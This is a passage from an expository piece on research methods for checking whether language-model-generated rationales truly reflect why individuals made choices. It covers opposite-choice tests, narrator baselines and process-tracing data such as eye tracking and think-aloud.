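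These group results don't show which people went by supplies. To test a model's rationales for individuals, the researcher could give it each person's earlier messages and have it write a rationale before the person chooses. Suppose the rationales cite supplies for half of the people. If they correctly identify who goes by supplies, the fuller box should lower the share picking A more in that half, for example by 40 points, compared with 10 points in the other half. If the share falls by 25 points in both halves, the rationales are right that supplies matter but don't identify to whom, and any that cite supplies for the right person do so by luck.

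A weakness of the test is that changing one thing often changes another. A longer reply may also look more thorough, and a box with peroxide in it may suggest that peroxide is the proper remedy. It helps to repeat the test and change the same factor in a different way, for instance by changing which ingredients each reply calls for and leaving the box alone.

Simulated people would be a poor substitute for human participants in this experiment, though they would be cheaper. Hullman and colleagues cite a comparison of language models with the human participants in 156 published studies. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. Simulated people might well respond to the color of the tablecloth because color sounds like something that should matter.

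### Rationales for the opposite choice

Another test needs no new choices. The researcher tells one copy of a model, correctly, that Dana picked Reply A, tells a fresh copy, falsely, that she picked Reply B, and asks each why. The researcher then scores both rationales with the same evaluation that made the first look good, such as readers' ratings or an AI judge's score. If the rationale for B does equally well, the evaluation can't be measuring whether a rationale gives Dana's reasons, because she never chose B.

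Wang suggests swapping outcomes in this way but doesn't run the test. Research on choice blindness has run essentially the same test on people. Judging by its results, fluency, detail and apparent certainty would all fail as measures of faithfulness.

However, beating its opposite is only weak evidence that a rationale is faithful. If Reply A is the more sensible choice for most people, reasons for A will usually sound better than reasons for B. The test is useful for discarding bad measures, but it can't show which rationale is right, because the brevity, cupboard and color rationales could all beat their opposites.

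In *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026), a language model writes reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, and further steps condense these into 10 or 15 qualities, such as how private an action is or how emotional a film is. After a person chooses, the system shows what it would infer, for example that they love emotional films, and the person can confirm or correct it. In experiments on moral dilemmas and films, with about 450 people each, these corrections further improved predictions of choices the system had not learned from.

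This is better than asking people whether a finished explanation sounds right, because it checks what they say against their later choices. But people can only correct what the system shows them, and a language model tends to suggest sensible reasons. Wojtowicz and colleagues count this as an advantage, since a student who chose Brown University over Penn State probably liked the small classes, and nobody would suppose it was because Brown comes earlier in the alphabet. They are surely right about universities. But when shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings, their choices depended on the position of the pairs, a reason as arbitrary as alphabetical order, and no shopper mentioned it.

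### A narrator that sees only the choice

Researchers can also compare the model's rationales with those of a narrator, a second model that is given the question, the two replies and the recorded choice, and writes a plausible reason for that choice. If the narrator does as well on the same test, the first model's success doesn't show that its rationales contain more information about the person than the narrator's do.

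Wang also proposes this comparison but doesn't run it. Joshi and colleagues ran a similar test on survey respondents, using people's own reasons in place of the first model's. People's own reasons did not predict their other answers significantly better than GPT-4's best style of reasons did. This is more likely because the test wasn't sensitive enough than because people barely explain themselves better than a narrator does. For example, the story about Garrison Keillor's heart valve explains a good deal about why one person thought medical treatment was worth its cost, but it helps little in predicting that person's views on other subjects.

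The comparison is therefore only as informative as the test applied to both sets of rationales. In the invented experiment, a narrator could write the cupboard rationale for everyone who picked Reply A and be right about at least 36% of them. A model would have to beat that rate by identifying which people chose based on supplies. If it only tied with the narrator, its rationales could still be true, since the narrator's guesses may also be correct, but the test would give no more reason to trust them than the narrator's.

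### Watching people choose, and listening to them

Process data are most useful for ruling explanations out. If a recording shows that Dana clicked Reply A before Reply B appeared on her screen, then B's need for peroxide can't have influenced her, and the cupboard rationale is wrong on that point. The same recording would count against any other rationale that depends on the content of Reply B.

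Confirming an explanation this way is harder, because people can look at something without choosing because of it. Pachur and colleagues found that how often people opened a box depended mainly on how similar the two gambles were, and had little or no connection to how much weight they gave the information inside. If Dana's eyes kept returning to the list of ingredients, she might have been deciding on that basis, or she might have been trying to remember what one of them, peroxide, was.

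The results also depend on the method. Brandstätter and colleagues reviewed earlier studies of gambles and similar choices and noticed that people seem to compare like with like most often when they are asked to talk, least often when they use Mouselab, and somewhere in between when their eyes are tracked. In one 1983 study, about half of the eye movements fit this pattern, compared with more than two-thirds of what people said. Comparing two prizes may be easier to put into words than weighing a prize against its probability. Clicking on boxes in Mouselab takes more effort than moving one's eyes, which may change how people search. An explanation that holds up under only one of these methods may owe its success to the method.

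Pachur and colleagues also cite a study in which people explained in words how they thought about gambles. The reason people mentioned most often was the one that should decide the choice according to the priority heuristic. This is some of the best evidence for the heuristic, though this kind of method tends to favor it.

Thinking aloud would be especially useful in Dana's case. If she read Reply B and said "I don't have any peroxide" before she picked A, the cupboard rationale would have strong support, because she would have mentioned the reason before she had a choice to justify. The researcher would still have to swap the replies to check whether their order had influenced her without her noticing.
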